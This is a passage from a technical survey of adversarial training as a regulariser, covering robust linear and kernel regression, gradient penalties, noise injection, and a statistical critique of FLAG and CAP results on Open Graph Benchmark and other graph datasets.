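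For Gaussian noise and p features of limited size, the recommended radius is proportional to √(log p / n), where n is the number of training examples, so it halves when the amount of data quadruples. Robustness training keeps the radius fixed at the size of the expected attack, however much data there is. With enough data, the recommended radius lies above the interpolation threshold, so the guarantee does not cover models that fit the noise exactly.

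The theory fixes how the radius should scale, but leaves a constant to choose. On the wheat data, Ribeiro and colleagues computed a radius from the formula, using random numbers in place of the unknown noise. Adversarial training with this radius performed about as well as lasso with λ chosen by cross-validation, which tries many values and scores each on held-out parts of the training data.

Square-root lasso, which minimises the root-mean-square residual plus λ‖β‖₁, can also be tuned without knowing the noise level. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that it belongs to the same family as adversarial training. In square-root lasso, the attacker can perturb some examples more than others, provided that the root-mean-square size of the perturbations stays within ε. In adversarial training, every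 example has the same limit. The paper proves that the radius can be set without knowing the noise level for both methods and all the intermediate ones. The error falls at least as fast as 1/√n in general, and at least as fast as 1/n if few true coefficients are nonzero and the features are not too strongly correlated.

All these guarantees are upper bounds on the error at the training inputs, measured against the noise-free true values. They show that a radius is safe, but another radius may do better on new data.

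### Perturbing features in a kernel model

Kernel methods extend linear regression to curved functions. They replace each input x with a long, sometimes infinite, vector of features φ(x) and fit a linear function of those features. A kernel function gives the inner product of any two feature vectors without computing the vectors themselves. The norm ‖f‖ of the fitted function measures its complexity, and kernel ridge regression penalises ‖f‖².

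Finding the worst perturbation of x is generally intractable here, because the prediction is no longer linear in x. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, perturb φ(x) instead. The prediction is linear in φ(x), so the earlier derivation applies unchanged and the worst squared error is

$$\big( |y - f(x)| + \varepsilon \lVert f \rVert \big)^2$$

A perturbed feature vector usually does not correspond to any real input, just as a perturbed word embedding does not correspond to any word. An attacker who can perturb the features directly therefore has more freedom than one who can only change the input x, so the formula gives an upper bound on the damage from any change to x that moves its features by at most ε.

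To fit the model, Ribeiro and colleagues alternate between a kernel ridge regression, in which each example has its own weight, and an update of those weights and of the ridge penalty. The procedure usually needs only a few rounds. When it finishes, the ridge penalty has the strength

$$\lambda = \varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon \cdot \frac{\text{average } |r_i|}{\lVert f \rVert}$$

Noisy data increase this λ and a complex target function reduces it, which is what someone tuning ridge by hand would aim for.

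When ε is proportional to 1/√n, the error bound for adversarial training is proportional to σR/√n, where σ is the size of the noise and R is the norm of the true function. Kernel ridge regression can match this bound if the user knows the ratio σ/R and sets λ accordingly. If the user chooses λ without knowing the ratio, the bound for ridge regression is proportional to (σ² + R²)/√n. For σ = 0.1 and R = 1, ignoring constant factors, the bound is 0.1/√n for adversarial training and 1.01/√n for ridge regression without the ratio.

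On several regression benchmarks, adversarial training with its default radius scored as well as or better than ridge regression with λ chosen by cross-validation. Small advantages over ridge may arise because cross-validation tried only four values of λ. The kernel width also still had to be tuned. The result does support the more modest claim that the default radius can replace a search over λ.

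The scores for Abalone, a dataset of shellfish measurements, show how much a larger radius worsens the model's predictions. Each score is an R² value, the share of the variation in the test outcomes that the model explains. R² is negative if the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
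| Feature perturbation, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature perturbation, radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbation, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The default radius did not improve the clean score over ridge regression, but it made the model much harder to attack. The largest radius gave the best score under the ℓ∞ attack but reduced the clean score by a third.

### The gradient penalty in deep networks

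A deep network is not linear in its inputs or in any fixed set of features, so the exact formula no longer holds. For a small enough perturbation, though, the loss is close to a straight line, and the same argument applies to the line. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \; \approx \; L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_*$$

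For the gradient (3, −4) and a radius of 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 under an ℓ∞ limit and 0.5 under an ℓ2 limit, matching the increases computed in the opening section. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that training on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs halves the penalty. They also note that the ℓ2 version is double backpropagation, a regulariser that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve generalisation. With three passes, FLAG's perturbations average about one ascent step, so the penalty is approximately α‖g‖₁.

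In linear regression, the worst-case error can be computed exactly, so we can check how accurate the first-order approximation is. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the input is −2rβ, so the first-order penalty is 2ε|r|‖β‖∗. The approximation omits only ε²‖β‖∗². With a residual of 1 and ‖β‖₁ = 1.5, the worst-case errors are as follows.

| Radius ε | First-order estimate | Exact value |
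|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.061 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.25 |

The approximation also fails at any radius for examples that the model already fits perfectly. Their residual is zero, so the gradient is zero and the first-order penalty vanishes, while the true worst-case error is still ε²‖β‖∗².

In a network, the error in the linear approximation depends on how sharply the loss curves. If the gradient changes by at most c for each unit of distance, the error is at most cε²/2. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) uses a bound of this kind to justify the approximation for small perturbations. The evidence varies on how small they have to be. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained image classifiers with the gradient penalty and with adversarial examples and found that the results matched closely. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial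 Training* (2021) reports that training on the linearised loss generally does worse than training on adversarial examples, because the loss is highly nonlinear.

The two findings are compatible if the approximation holds only up to a certain radius. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) found such a limit for a related linear approximation. Its regulariser matched three-step PGD training up to a relative ℓ2 radius of 0.02 and 40-step training up to 0.012, but fell behind at larger radii. Another approach is to train the network so that the approximation stays accurate. Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement, a method by Rocamora and colleagues described in *SORA* (2026), takes two randomly perturbed copies of an input and a point on the line between them. It penalises the network if the loss at that point differs from the linear interpolation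 between the losses at the two copies.

In a linear model, the dual norm of β is the same for every input, so shrinking it reduces sensitivity everywhere. A network's gradient, however, varies between inputs, and training penalises it only at or near the training examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient sizes differed strikingly between the training and test sets, which suggests that the smoothing does not fully carry over to new data.

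The other difference is that a network learns its features. In regression the features are fixed, so only smaller coefficients can reduce the penalty. If training perturbs a hidden layer, the network can also reduce the penalty by making that layer's outputs larger, as with the embeddings in the previous section. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this happen in networks whose hidden units had outputs with no upper limit, and concluded that perturbing the input was usually better.

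### Why random noise has a weaker effect

Adding random noise to the inputs is an older way to regularise a network. To first order, the noise changes the loss by the inner product of the noise and the gradient. If the noise has zero mean, this averages to zero, because it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. The regularising effect comes from the second-order term. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked it out for networks trained on squared error. For noise of variance v on each input, training minimises approximately

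$$\text{squared error} \; + \; v \sum_j \Big( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \Big)^2$$

where f is the network's output. The full second-order term also involves the curvature of f, but Bishop showed that this part vanishes at the minimum, to the same order of accuracy, because there the errors average to zero for each input. The result requires small noise, a flexible network and plenty of data.

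In linear regression the derivatives are the coefficients, so the penalty is v‖β‖₂², which is exactly the ridge penalty. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) derives a weighted ridge penalty for random-feature models, which are networks with a fixed random first layer.

In a linear model, adversarial perturbations have a much larger effect for their size than random ones, because their effects add up while random effects mostly cancel. With 100 weights of 0.1 and a limit of α on the change to each feature, the worst case moves the output by 10α, while uniform noise between −α and α typically moves it by about 0.6α.

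The difference in the penalty is larger still. If the residual is 1 and α = 0.01, the worst case raises the squared error from 1 to 1.21, while uniform noise raises it to 1.00003 on average. To add 0.21 on average, the noise would have to range over ±0.79, which is 79 times as wide. Random noise can be a strong regulariser if it is large enough, but a comparison at equal radius will favour the adversarial method. Even at matched strength the two penalties differ, since noise penalises the squared ℓ2 norm and an ℓ∞ attack penalises the ℓ1 norm.

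### When shrinkage lowers test error

Shrinking coefficients has two effects on test error. It reduces variance, which is how much the fitted model would change if it were trained on a different sample. It also adds bias, because the average fitted model moves away from the truth. Suppose a coefficient's true value is 1 and the training data give an unbiased estimate of it. Multiplying the estimate by two thirds changes its expected squared error as follows.

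| Variance of the estimate | Error before shrinking | Error after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (little data) | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 0.01 (plentiful data) | 0.010 | 0.116 |

With little data, shrinkage reduces variance by more than it adds bias. With plentiful data, there is almost no variance to remove, so the same shrinkage makes the error more than eleven times as large.

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, found that ℓ2-adversarial training on Gaussian data lowered the error on clean test data when the model had more coefficients than examples, and raised it once examples were plentiful. With unlimited data and a fixed radius, the solution is the true coefficient vector multiplied by a factor below 1, so the only effect is bias. If the true vector has a length equal to the noise's standard deviation and the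 radius is 0.5, their equations give a factor of about 0.52, and the clean squared error is 23% above the lowest possible value. Shrinking the radius ε in proportion to 1/√n avoids this, since the bias then disappears as the data grow.

In classification, multiplying every coefficient by the same positive factor does not reduce accuracy, because each score keeps its sign. Clean accuracy falls when the perturbation changes the relative sizes of the coefficients, which tilts the boundary between the classes. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that this can happen even with unlimited data. In its model, any positive radius adds a constant amount to the clean error, except when the underlying problem has only one dimension, so the boundary cannot tilt.

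Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, estimated bias and variance by training deep image classifiers on separate halves of the data, with ℓ∞ radii from 0 up to 20/255. Bias increased steadily with the radius and made up most of the error. Variance rose at first, peaked near the radius where the network could no longer fit all its perturbed training images, and then declined, whereas under shrinkage it would only fall. Logistic regression on simulated data showed roughly the same pattern, so the networks' nonlinearity is not the main cause. At the radii used for robustness training, then, the perturbation can increase both bias and variance, and the analogy with ridge and lasso does not reliably predict clean accuracy.

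## FLAG on the Open Graph Benchmark: gains, losses and ablations

The evidence that FLAG raises clean accuracy is experimental. Kong and colleagues compared scores with and without FLAG for 34 combinations of graph network and dataset, using ten datasets from OGB. The average score rose in 30 combinations, and in 21 of those the rise was clearly larger than the random variation between training runs. FLAG clearly lowered the score in two combinations.

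### How the comparison worked

Kong and colleagues trained each network with FLAG ten times, using different random seeds, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the test scores. They took most of the baseline scores, without FLAG, from other researchers' entries on OGB's public leaderboard. They added FLAG to the published code without changing the architecture or training settings. They kept M at 3 but set the step size α separately for each dataset and network, so FLAG had one adjustable setting that the baselines lacked.

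Besides the GCN and the GAT, the main backbones were GraphSAGE, the graph isomorphism network (GIN) and DeeperGCN. GraphSAGE learns a function that combines a node's state with a summary of its neighbours' states. GIN sums the neighbours' states and passes the total through a small network. DeeperGCN is designed for many more layers than usual. Some of the networks also had a virtual node, an artificial node with an edge to every other node, so that any two nodes are at most two steps apart.

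| Dataset | What the network predicts | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products | A product's category | Accuracy |
| ogbn-proteins | Which of 112 functions a protein has | ROC-AUC |
| ogbn-arxiv | A paper's subject area | Accuracy |
| ogbn-mag | Where a paper appeared | Accuracy |
| ogbl-ddi | Which drugs interact | Hits@20 |
| ogbl-collab | Which authors will collaborate | Hits@50 |
| ogbg-molhiv | Whether a molecule inhibits HIV | ROC-AUC |
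| ogbg-molpcba | A molecule's results in 128 biological tests | Average precision |
| ogbg-ppa | Which group of species a protein network comes from | Accuracy |
| ogbg-code | A function's name, from its code | F1 |

The scores below are percentages, and higher is better. ROC-AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50. Hits@20 is the share of true links that score higher than the 20th-highest-scoring false link. Average precision and F1 are high when a network finds most of the right answers and adds few wrong ones.

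Most of these datasets have a deliberate distribution shift between training and test data. OGB splits ogbn-products by sales rank, ogbn-proteins by species and the two networks of papers by time (*Node Property Prediction*), and it splits the molecular data by scaffold, the core structure of a molecule (*Graph Property Prediction*). On ogbn-products, models train on the best-selling 8% of products and are tested on the least popular 90%. A GAT with FLAG scored 92.5% on the validation products, which fall between those groups in sales, but only 81.8% on the test products.

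### Predictions about nodes and links

Each cell gives the mean test score without FLAG, then with it. A dash means that the leaderboard had no baseline.

| Backbone | ogbn-products | ogbn-proteins | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | – | 72.51 → 71.71 | 71.74 → 72.04 |
| GraphSAGE | 78.70 → 79.36 | 77.68 → 76.57 | 71.49 → 72.19 |
| GAT | 79.45 → 81.76 | – | 73.65 → 73.71 |
| DeeperGCN | 80.98 → 81.93 | 85.80 → 85.96 | 71.92 → 72.14 |

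The largest gain here is 2.31 points, for the GAT on ogbn-products. To judge it, we need to know how much the difference between two ten-run averages would vary by chance. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations without and with FLAG, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{10}}$$

For the GAT, the standard deviations are 0.59 and 0.45, so the gain is about ten times its standard error of 0.23. As a rule of thumb, a difference of more than twice its standard error is unlikely to come from the random seeds alone. Two gains in the table are below this threshold, the GAT's 0.06 points on ogbn-arxiv and DeeperGCN's 0.16 on ogbn-proteins. The two losses on ogbn-proteins are more than four times their standard errors.

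The test accounts only for the randomness of training, not for differences between Kong and colleagues' set-up and that of whoever posted the baseline. Among 34 comparisons, one or two would also pass by chance.

On ogbn-mag, a graph with several node types where only papers have features, FLAG raised the accuracy of a relational GCN from 46.78% to 47.37%. The gain is just over twice its standard error.

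The biggest gains were in link prediction. On ogbl-ddi, Kong and colleagues raised Hits@20 from 37.07 to 51.41 for the GCN and from 53.90 to 63.31 for GraphSAGE. Scores on this dataset have standard deviations of about 4 to 6 points across seeds, but both gains are larger than that. On ogbl-collab, the GCN gained 1.47 points, from 44.75 to 46.22, and GraphSAGE gained 0.34, which is within the noise.

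The perturbation may not account for all of FLAG's gains on link prediction. A link predictor learns to score true edges high and random pairs of unconnected nodes low. Kong and colleagues drew new random pairs during FLAG's ascent steps, so each weight update could use several sets of pairs instead of the usual one. Running the same number of passes with new pairs but no perturbation would separate the two effects.

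### Predictions about whole graphs

| Backbone | ogbg-molhiv | ogbg-molpcba | ogbg-ppa | ogbg-code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 76.06 → 76.83 | 20.20 → 21.16 | 68.39 → 68.38 | 31.63 → 32.09 |
| GCN, virtual node | 75.99 → 75.45 | 24.24 → 24.83 | 68.57 → 69.44 | 32.63 → 33.16 |
| GIN | 75.58 → 76.54 | 22.66 → 23.95 | 68.92 → 69.05 | 31.63 → 32.41 |
| GIN, virtual node | 77.07 → 77.48 | 27.03 → 28.34 | 70.37 → 72.45 | 32.04 → 32.96 |
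| DeeperGCN | 78.58 → 79.42 | 27.81 → 28.42 | 77.12 → 77.52 | – |

The evidence is strongest on ogbg-molpcba and ogbg-code, where every network's gain was more than three times its standard error. On ogbg-molhiv, none of the five differences reaches twice its standard error. DeeperGCN's gain of 0.84 points, for example, has a standard error of 0.53. The only loss there was for the GCN with a virtual node. Kong and colleagues suggest that the virtual node had already hurt this network and that FLAG made the harm worse. But the virtual node had lowered the score by only 0.07 points, and FLAG's further drop of 0.54 has a standard error of 0.63, so it is possible that neither harmed the network.

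On ogbg-molhiv, validation scores fell slightly with FLAG for all five networks, by at most 0.41 points, while four of the five test scores rose. Someone who used validation scores to decide whether to adopt FLAG would have rejected it for all five. With DeeperGCN on ogbn-products, the validation score also fell, by 0.17 points, while the test score rose by 0.95. The test products there differ more from the training data than the validation products do, so this could mean that FLAG helps more as the distribution shift grows. However, the drop in the validation score is small enough to be noise.

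On ogbg-ppa, FLAG had almost no effect on the GCN and the GIN without a virtual node, but with one they gained 0.87 and 2.08 points. On ogbg-molpcba, the GIN gained about 1.3 points with or without a virtual node, and the GCN gained less with one. A virtual node adds about 1.45 million weights to either network on both datasets. The extra weights could increase overfitting and leave more for a regulariser to correct, which might explain the results on ogbg-ppa but not those on ogbg-molpcba.

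### The losses on ogbn-proteins

The ogbn-proteins graph has features on its edges but none on its nodes, so researchers must build node features themselves. The GCN and GraphSAGE baselines give each protein the average of the features on its edges, whereas DeeperGCN uses their sum. FLAG lowered the scores of GCN and GraphSAGE and slightly raised that of DeeperGCN. Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that it matters how the node features are built. Their wider conjecture is that adversarial perturbations help most when features are discrete, but this does not explain the difference here, because the averages and sums are both continuous.

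They also trained DeeperGCN on averaged features, and even large perturbations did not change its result. This weakens their account, because averaging alone did not make FLAG harmful. Training the GCN and GraphSAGE on summed features would be a more direct test. The benefit from sums is also uncertain, since DeeperGCN's gain of 0.16 points is only 1.6 times its standard error.

The size of the perturbation relative to the features also differed. The graph has 132,534 proteins and 39.6 million edges, or about 600 edges per protein, so a summed feature is typically about 600 times as large as an averaged one. The step size was 0.008 for DeeperGCN and 0.001 for the other two networks. Relative to the features, DeeperGCN's perturbation was therefore about 75 times smaller, and it may have been too small to help or harm. Because the network, the features and the relative step size all changed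 together, the comparison cannot show which of them caused the losses.

On this dataset, at least, the loss from FLAG was visible in the validation scores, which fell by 0.28 points for the GCN and 0.50 for GraphSAGE.

### How FLAG interacts with the sampling method

Large graphs often do not fit in a graphics card's memory, so researchers train on pieces of them. Kong and colleagues trained GraphSAGE on ogbn-products in three such ways. Neighbour sampling uses a random selection of each node's neighbours. Cluster sampling divides the graph into densely connected groups and trains on a few groups at a time. GraphSAINT draws random subgraphs.

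| Sampling method | Without FLAG | With FLAG |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour sampling | 78.70 ± 0.36 | 79.36 ± 0.57 |
| Cluster sampling | 78.97 ± 0.33 | 78.60 ± 0.27 |
| GraphSAINT | 79.08 ± 0.24 | 79.60 ± 0.19 |

The loss with cluster sampling is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably real, but Kong and colleagues do not explain it. Splitting the graph into groups cannot be the whole reason, because DeeperGCN also trained on groups of nodes from this graph, though randomly chosen ones, and gained 0.95 points with FLAG.

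Neighbour sampling also acts as a mild regulariser, because the network trains on a different part of each neighbourhood every time. Kong and colleagues report that GraphSAGE scored 78.50% when trained on the whole graph at once, so FLAG raised accuracy by more than three times as much as sampling did. They also found that DropEdge, which deletes random edges during training, did not improve accuracy even without FLAG.

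### Comparing FLAG with other adversarial methods

Kong and colleagues compared FLAG with earlier methods and tested parts of its design using GAT on ogbn-products, FLAG's clearest success among the node tasks. PGD and free training used eight ascent steps, while FreeLB and FLAG used three.

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.45 ± 0.59 |
| Free training | 79.42 ± 0.84 |
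| FLAG, a third of the epochs | 80.64 ± 0.74 |
| PGD | 80.96 ± 0.41 |
| FreeLB | 81.28 ± 0.73 |
| FLAG, equal steps for all nodes | 81.29 ± 0.39 |
| FLAG, double steps for unlabelled nodes | 81.76 ± 0.45 |

FLAG's accuracy is 0.48 points higher than FreeLB's, which is 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, so Kong and colleagues overstate this result when they write that FLAG beats the other methods by a large margin. When FLAG uses the same step size for all nodes, its accuracy is almost identical to FreeLB's, so any advantage seems to come from perturbing unlabelled nodes more strongly. That change raised accuracy by 0.47 points, or 2.5 times its standard error, and FreeLB could presumably adopt it too.

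PGD raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points here, so a network can benefit without FLAG's mixture of small and large perturbations. FLAG with equal steps scored 0.33 points higher than PGD, again within the noise, but used a third as many passes per update. It is also hard to tell whether mixing sizes helps, because the two methods took different numbers of steps.

Free training did not help, perhaps because of the stale gradients described earlier. It may also have run for fewer epochs, as free training usually does, but FLAG still helped when Kong and colleagues cut its epochs to a third. That shortened run took about as long as ordinary training, and its accuracy was 1.19 points higher, so about half of FLAG's gain requires almost no extra time. The full gain requires roughly three times as much computation, and the comparison does not include an ordinary run given the same extra time.

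### Dropout, batch normalisation and depth

FLAG improved a network that already used dropout. On ogbn-products, the GAT scored 75.67% without dropout, 79.45% with dropout and 81.76% with both dropout and FLAG. The effects of the two regularisers evidently do not overlap completely, though dropout made the larger difference. Kong and colleagues' dropout table has no run with FLAG alone, so we cannot tell how much of dropout's benefit FLAG could provide by itself.

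Batch normalisation rescales each unit's output using the mean and variance of that output over the current batch. It raised the GAT's accuracy on ogbn-arxiv from 73.29% to 73.65%. Adding FLAG raised it to 73.71%, a further gain too small to distinguish from noise. This GAT also used label propagation, which passes known labels along the edges, so it was a stronger baseline than a standard GAT.

Batch normalisation can cause problems in adversarial training because the network estimates the averages and variances used for normalisation on perturbed inputs and then applies them to clean ones. Image researchers had addressed this by keeping separate statistics for clean and perturbed inputs. The 2020 version of Kong and colleagues' paper suggests combining this approach with FLAG but does not test it. FLAG has no strictly clean pass for collecting the clean statistics, so it would need either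 an extra pass or a rule that treats the first, noisy pass as clean.

Adding layers to a graph network often lowers its accuracy, because repeated averaging over neighbours makes the nodes' states increasingly alike. Kong and colleagues trained GraphSAGE on ogbn-arxiv at several depths and found that FLAG consistently improved results. FLAG also improved DeeperGCN on all six of its datasets, which shows that the method works in deep networks, although only three of those gains exceed twice their standard error.

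### The missing comparison with random noise

The comparison of training methods does not include a run with random noise of the same size as FLAG's perturbations. If each feature's gradient keeps its sign, FLAG's typical change to a feature is about 1.4α over the three passes, which uniform noise between −2.4α and 2.4α would match. Without such a run, we do not know whether the GAT improved because FLAG follows the gradient or because any small disturbance of the features helps.

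Under the gradient-penalty theory in the previous section, random noise as small as FLAG's perturbations should do very little. If such noise worked as well as FLAG, the gradient penalty could not be the main reason for the improvement. Random perturbations did achieve part of virtual adversarial training's improvement on images, which is some reason to check.

A run with three passes and no perturbation would also be useful, because FLAG averages the weight gradient over three dropout patterns, one for each pass, and this averaging reduces noise. PGD's gain suggests that the averaging is not the main cause of FLAG's gain, since PGD uses the weight gradient from a single pass, but it could explain part of the remaining difference between the two methods.

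Kong and colleagues also plotted the loss around one molecular graph for a GIN trained with FLAG and one trained without it, and found a smoother surface with FLAG. A gradient penalty should have this effect, but one graph is weak evidence, and noise could also smooth the loss.

### FLAG on the leaderboards since 2020

When Kong and colleagues published their results in October 2020, FLAG set records on ogbg-molpcba, ogbg-ppa and ogbg-code, each time by improving the network that already had the highest score on the leaderboard. Its ogbg-code record lasted until February 2021, when OGB listed the network DAGNN at 34.54, compared with FLAG's 33.16. OGB later replaced the dataset with ogbg-code2, on which the GCN with a virtual node scores about half as much. No entry on the new leaderboard has FLAG in its name.

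On OGB's other three whole-graph leaderboards, whose latest entry dates from March 2026, the best entries that name FLAG rank as follows.

| Dataset | Best entry naming FLAG | Rank | Score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbg-molhiv | DeeperGCN | 18 | 79.42 | 84.76 |
| ogbg-molpcba | RandomGIN, virtual node | 15 | 28.81 | 32.04 |
| ogbg-ppa | DeeperGCN | 8 | 77.52 | 82.58 |

These leaderboards make FLAG look slightly more reliable than it was. They include all of Kong and colleagues' results except the two that failed to beat their baselines, the GCN with a virtual node on ogbg-molhiv and the plain GCN on ogbg-ppa. Both results appear in the paper.

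The entry names also omit at least one important use of FLAG. Graphormer, which ranks third on ogbg-molpcba and fourteenth on ogbg-molhiv, used it too. Ying, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?*, built Graphormer from a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in which every node can use information directly from every other node. They trained it on 3.8 million molecules, then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on each smaller dataset. Because the networks had at least 47 million weights and ogbg-molhiv has only 41,127 molecules, they expected overfitting and added FLAG during fine-tuning.

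They also restored the projection that Kong and colleagues had dropped. On ogbg-molpcba, they used four steps, set both the step size and the maximum perturbation to 0.001, and found that FLAG's settings hardly affected the results. The settings mattered a great deal on ogbg-molhiv, where they searched 64 combinations, with four values each for the number of steps, the step size and the maximum perturbation. They chose two steps and a maximum perturbation of 0, which presumably turns the projection off, since otherwise there would be no perturbation.

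Graphormer with FLAG reached 31.39 on ogbg-molpcba and 80.51 on ogbg-molhiv, but Ying and colleagues did not report a run without FLAG, so its contribution is unknown. They also fine-tuned a GIN with a virtual node, pre-trained on the same 3.8 million molecules as Graphormer, which scored 29.02 and 77.80. The GIN's listed settings do not include FLAG, so Graphormer's lead could come partly from FLAG and partly from its architecture.

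Better training of ordinary networks has since produced gains as large as FLAG's. On ogbg-molhiv, OGB lists a GIN from January 2026 that scores 79.08 with 32,385 weights. The GIN that Kong and colleagues used had 1.9 million weights and scored 75.58, or 76.54 with FLAG. For ogbn-products, OpenCodePapers' *node property prediction on ogbn products* lists a GCN from 2024 at 82.33%, above both the GAT and DeeperGCN with FLAG. It also lists a linear model from October 2020 with 4,747 weights, which reached 82.54% by using the graph and the known labels to correct its predictions. FLAG might improve these models too, but we can't tell by how much from its gains over the 2020 baselines.

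## Later tests of FLAG, on other graphs and under attack

FLAG's results are more mixed on other graphs than on OGB. In one set of later tests, it raised the clean score in nine of twelve settings and lowered it in three. In another, it changed the scores on six graphs by amounts small enough to be due to chance, and random noise did about as well or better. There are almost no tests of whether FLAG protects a network against a strong attack.

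Both sets of clean scores come from papers that propose a rival method and use FLAG as a baseline. Their authors had less reason to tune FLAG carefully than to tune their own method.

### CAP: perturbing the weights as well as the features

Xue, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CAP*, start from the shape of the loss around a trained network. They move the weights a distance a in a random direction and plot how the loss changes, then do the same with the node features:

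$$g_\theta(a) = L(\theta + a\,d_\theta, X, y), \qquad g_X(a) = L(\theta, X + a\,d_X, y)$$

The random directions d are scaled to match the size of each layer's weights and of the feature matrix. Without this scaling, a network could look flatter because its weights were larger. If the loss climbs steeply as a moves away from zero, the network is in a sharp minimum. The usual argument against sharp minima is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss much more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

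For a GCN on Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, ordinary training led to the sharpest minimum, FLAG to a flatter one and CAP to the flattest. Test accuracy rose in the same order. This compares only three training methods on one graph, so it is weak evidence that flatness caused the higher accuracy.

CAP (co-adversarial perturbation) begins with S epochs of ordinary training, because Xue and colleagues found that early perturbation slows the rapid initial drop in the loss. In most later epochs, it finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. In every Fth epoch, it perturbs the node features instead, using three steps of PGD. Xue and colleagues tuned F, S and the step size, whereas FLAG has only the step size to tune.

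The table gives mean test scores over ten runs. They are ROC-AUC for Yelp and ogbn-proteins and accuracy for the rest.

| Dataset | Backbone | Ordinary training | FLAG | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | GCN | 88.14 | 88.92 | 89.70 |
| Pubmed | GraphSAGE | 89.32 | 89.91 | 90.26 |
| Pubmed | GAT | 90.10 | 89.56 | 90.17 |
| Yelp | GraphSAGE | 87.89 | 88.82 | 88.97 |
| Yelp | GAT | 76.80 | 77.38 | 77.56 |
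| ogbn-arxiv | GCN | 71.74 | 71.90 | 72.12 |
| ogbn-arxiv | GraphSAGE | 71.49 | 72.19 | 72.34 |
| ogbn-arxiv | GAT | 73.65 | 73.66 | 73.72 |
| ogbn-products | GraphSAGE | 78.70 | 79.09 | 79.33 |
| ogbn-products | GAT | 79.45 | 81.55 | 81.89 |
| ogbn-proteins | GCN | 72.51 | 71.71 | 73.50 |
| ogbn-proteins | GraphSAGE | 76.91 | 76.44 | 77.53 |

The OGB rows add little to what Kong and colleagues had already reported. Six of the seven baseline scores are identical to theirs, as are two of the FLAG scores, including the one that shows FLAG hurting the GCN on ogbn-proteins. GraphSAGE's score also fell on that dataset, but the drop is only about 1.1 times its standard error. The new evidence comes from Pubmed and Yelp, where FLAG helped in four settings and hurt in one, each time by more than three times the standard error.

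FLAG also improved GraphSAGE on Yelp with all three sampling methods, by 0.93 points with neighbour sampling, 0.19 with cluster sampling and 0.37 with GraphSAINT. On ogbn-products, cluster sampling had caused FLAG to lower performance instead of raising it, but the Yelp result shows that this does not happen on every graph.

### Do dense graphs explain the losses?

Xue and colleagues give two reasons for FLAG's losses, one of which is graph density. They argue that in a dense graph, even slight changes to the features can add up to a large change in a node's state when the network collects them from many neighbours.

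In a GCN, density alone cannot make a perturbation grow. If nodes have similar degrees, the weights on a node and its neighbours add up to about one, so the first layer averages the perturbations rather than summing them. Density could still matter because averaging over more neighbours leaves less signal to tell nodes apart. An average over 600 unrelated neighbours varies far less from node to node than an average over five. Adversarial shifts that all point the same way do not shrink when averaged, so they would be larger relative to that signal.

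However, the scores fit the density explanation poorly. FLAG's one clear new loss was with the GAT on Pubmed, the sparsest of the five graphs, which has between four and five links per node. Its largest gain was also with the GAT, on ogbn-products, the second-densest graph, which has about 50 links per node. FLAG helped the GCN and GraphSAGE on Pubmed, so the outcome there depended on the backbone.

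The other reason they give is that FLAG perturbs the features in every epoch, which pushes the network to fit perturbed data and so fit clean data less well. Their ablation on ogbn-proteins partly tests this, because it includes a version of CAP that perturbs only the features, and only in every Fth epoch, with ordinary training in between.

| Training method | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.51 ± 0.35 | 76.91 ± 1.02 |
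| FLAG | 71.71 ± 0.50 | 76.44 ± 0.81 |
| Occasional feature perturbation only | 72.05 ± 1.04 | 76.53 ± 0.93 |
| Weight perturbation only | 72.72 ± 1.25 | 76.74 ± 0.41 |
| CAP (both) | 73.50 ± 1.16 | 77.53 ± 0.70 |

Perturbing the features less often left both networks' scores within one standard error of FLAG and slightly below ordinary training. Scores improved only when CAP perturbed both features and weights, so the ablation does not support the idea that FLAG's lower scores come from perturbing too often.

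The evidence for a delayed start is better. Xue and colleagues trained a GCN on Pubmed for 500 epochs and varied the number of ordinary epochs before CAP began. Accuracy was 89.45% with none, 90.55% with 100, 90.06% with 200 and 89.40% with 400. FLAG perturbs the features from the first update and could easily be delayed in the same way, but they tested the delay only with CAP.

### Seven more graphs, and a comparison with noise

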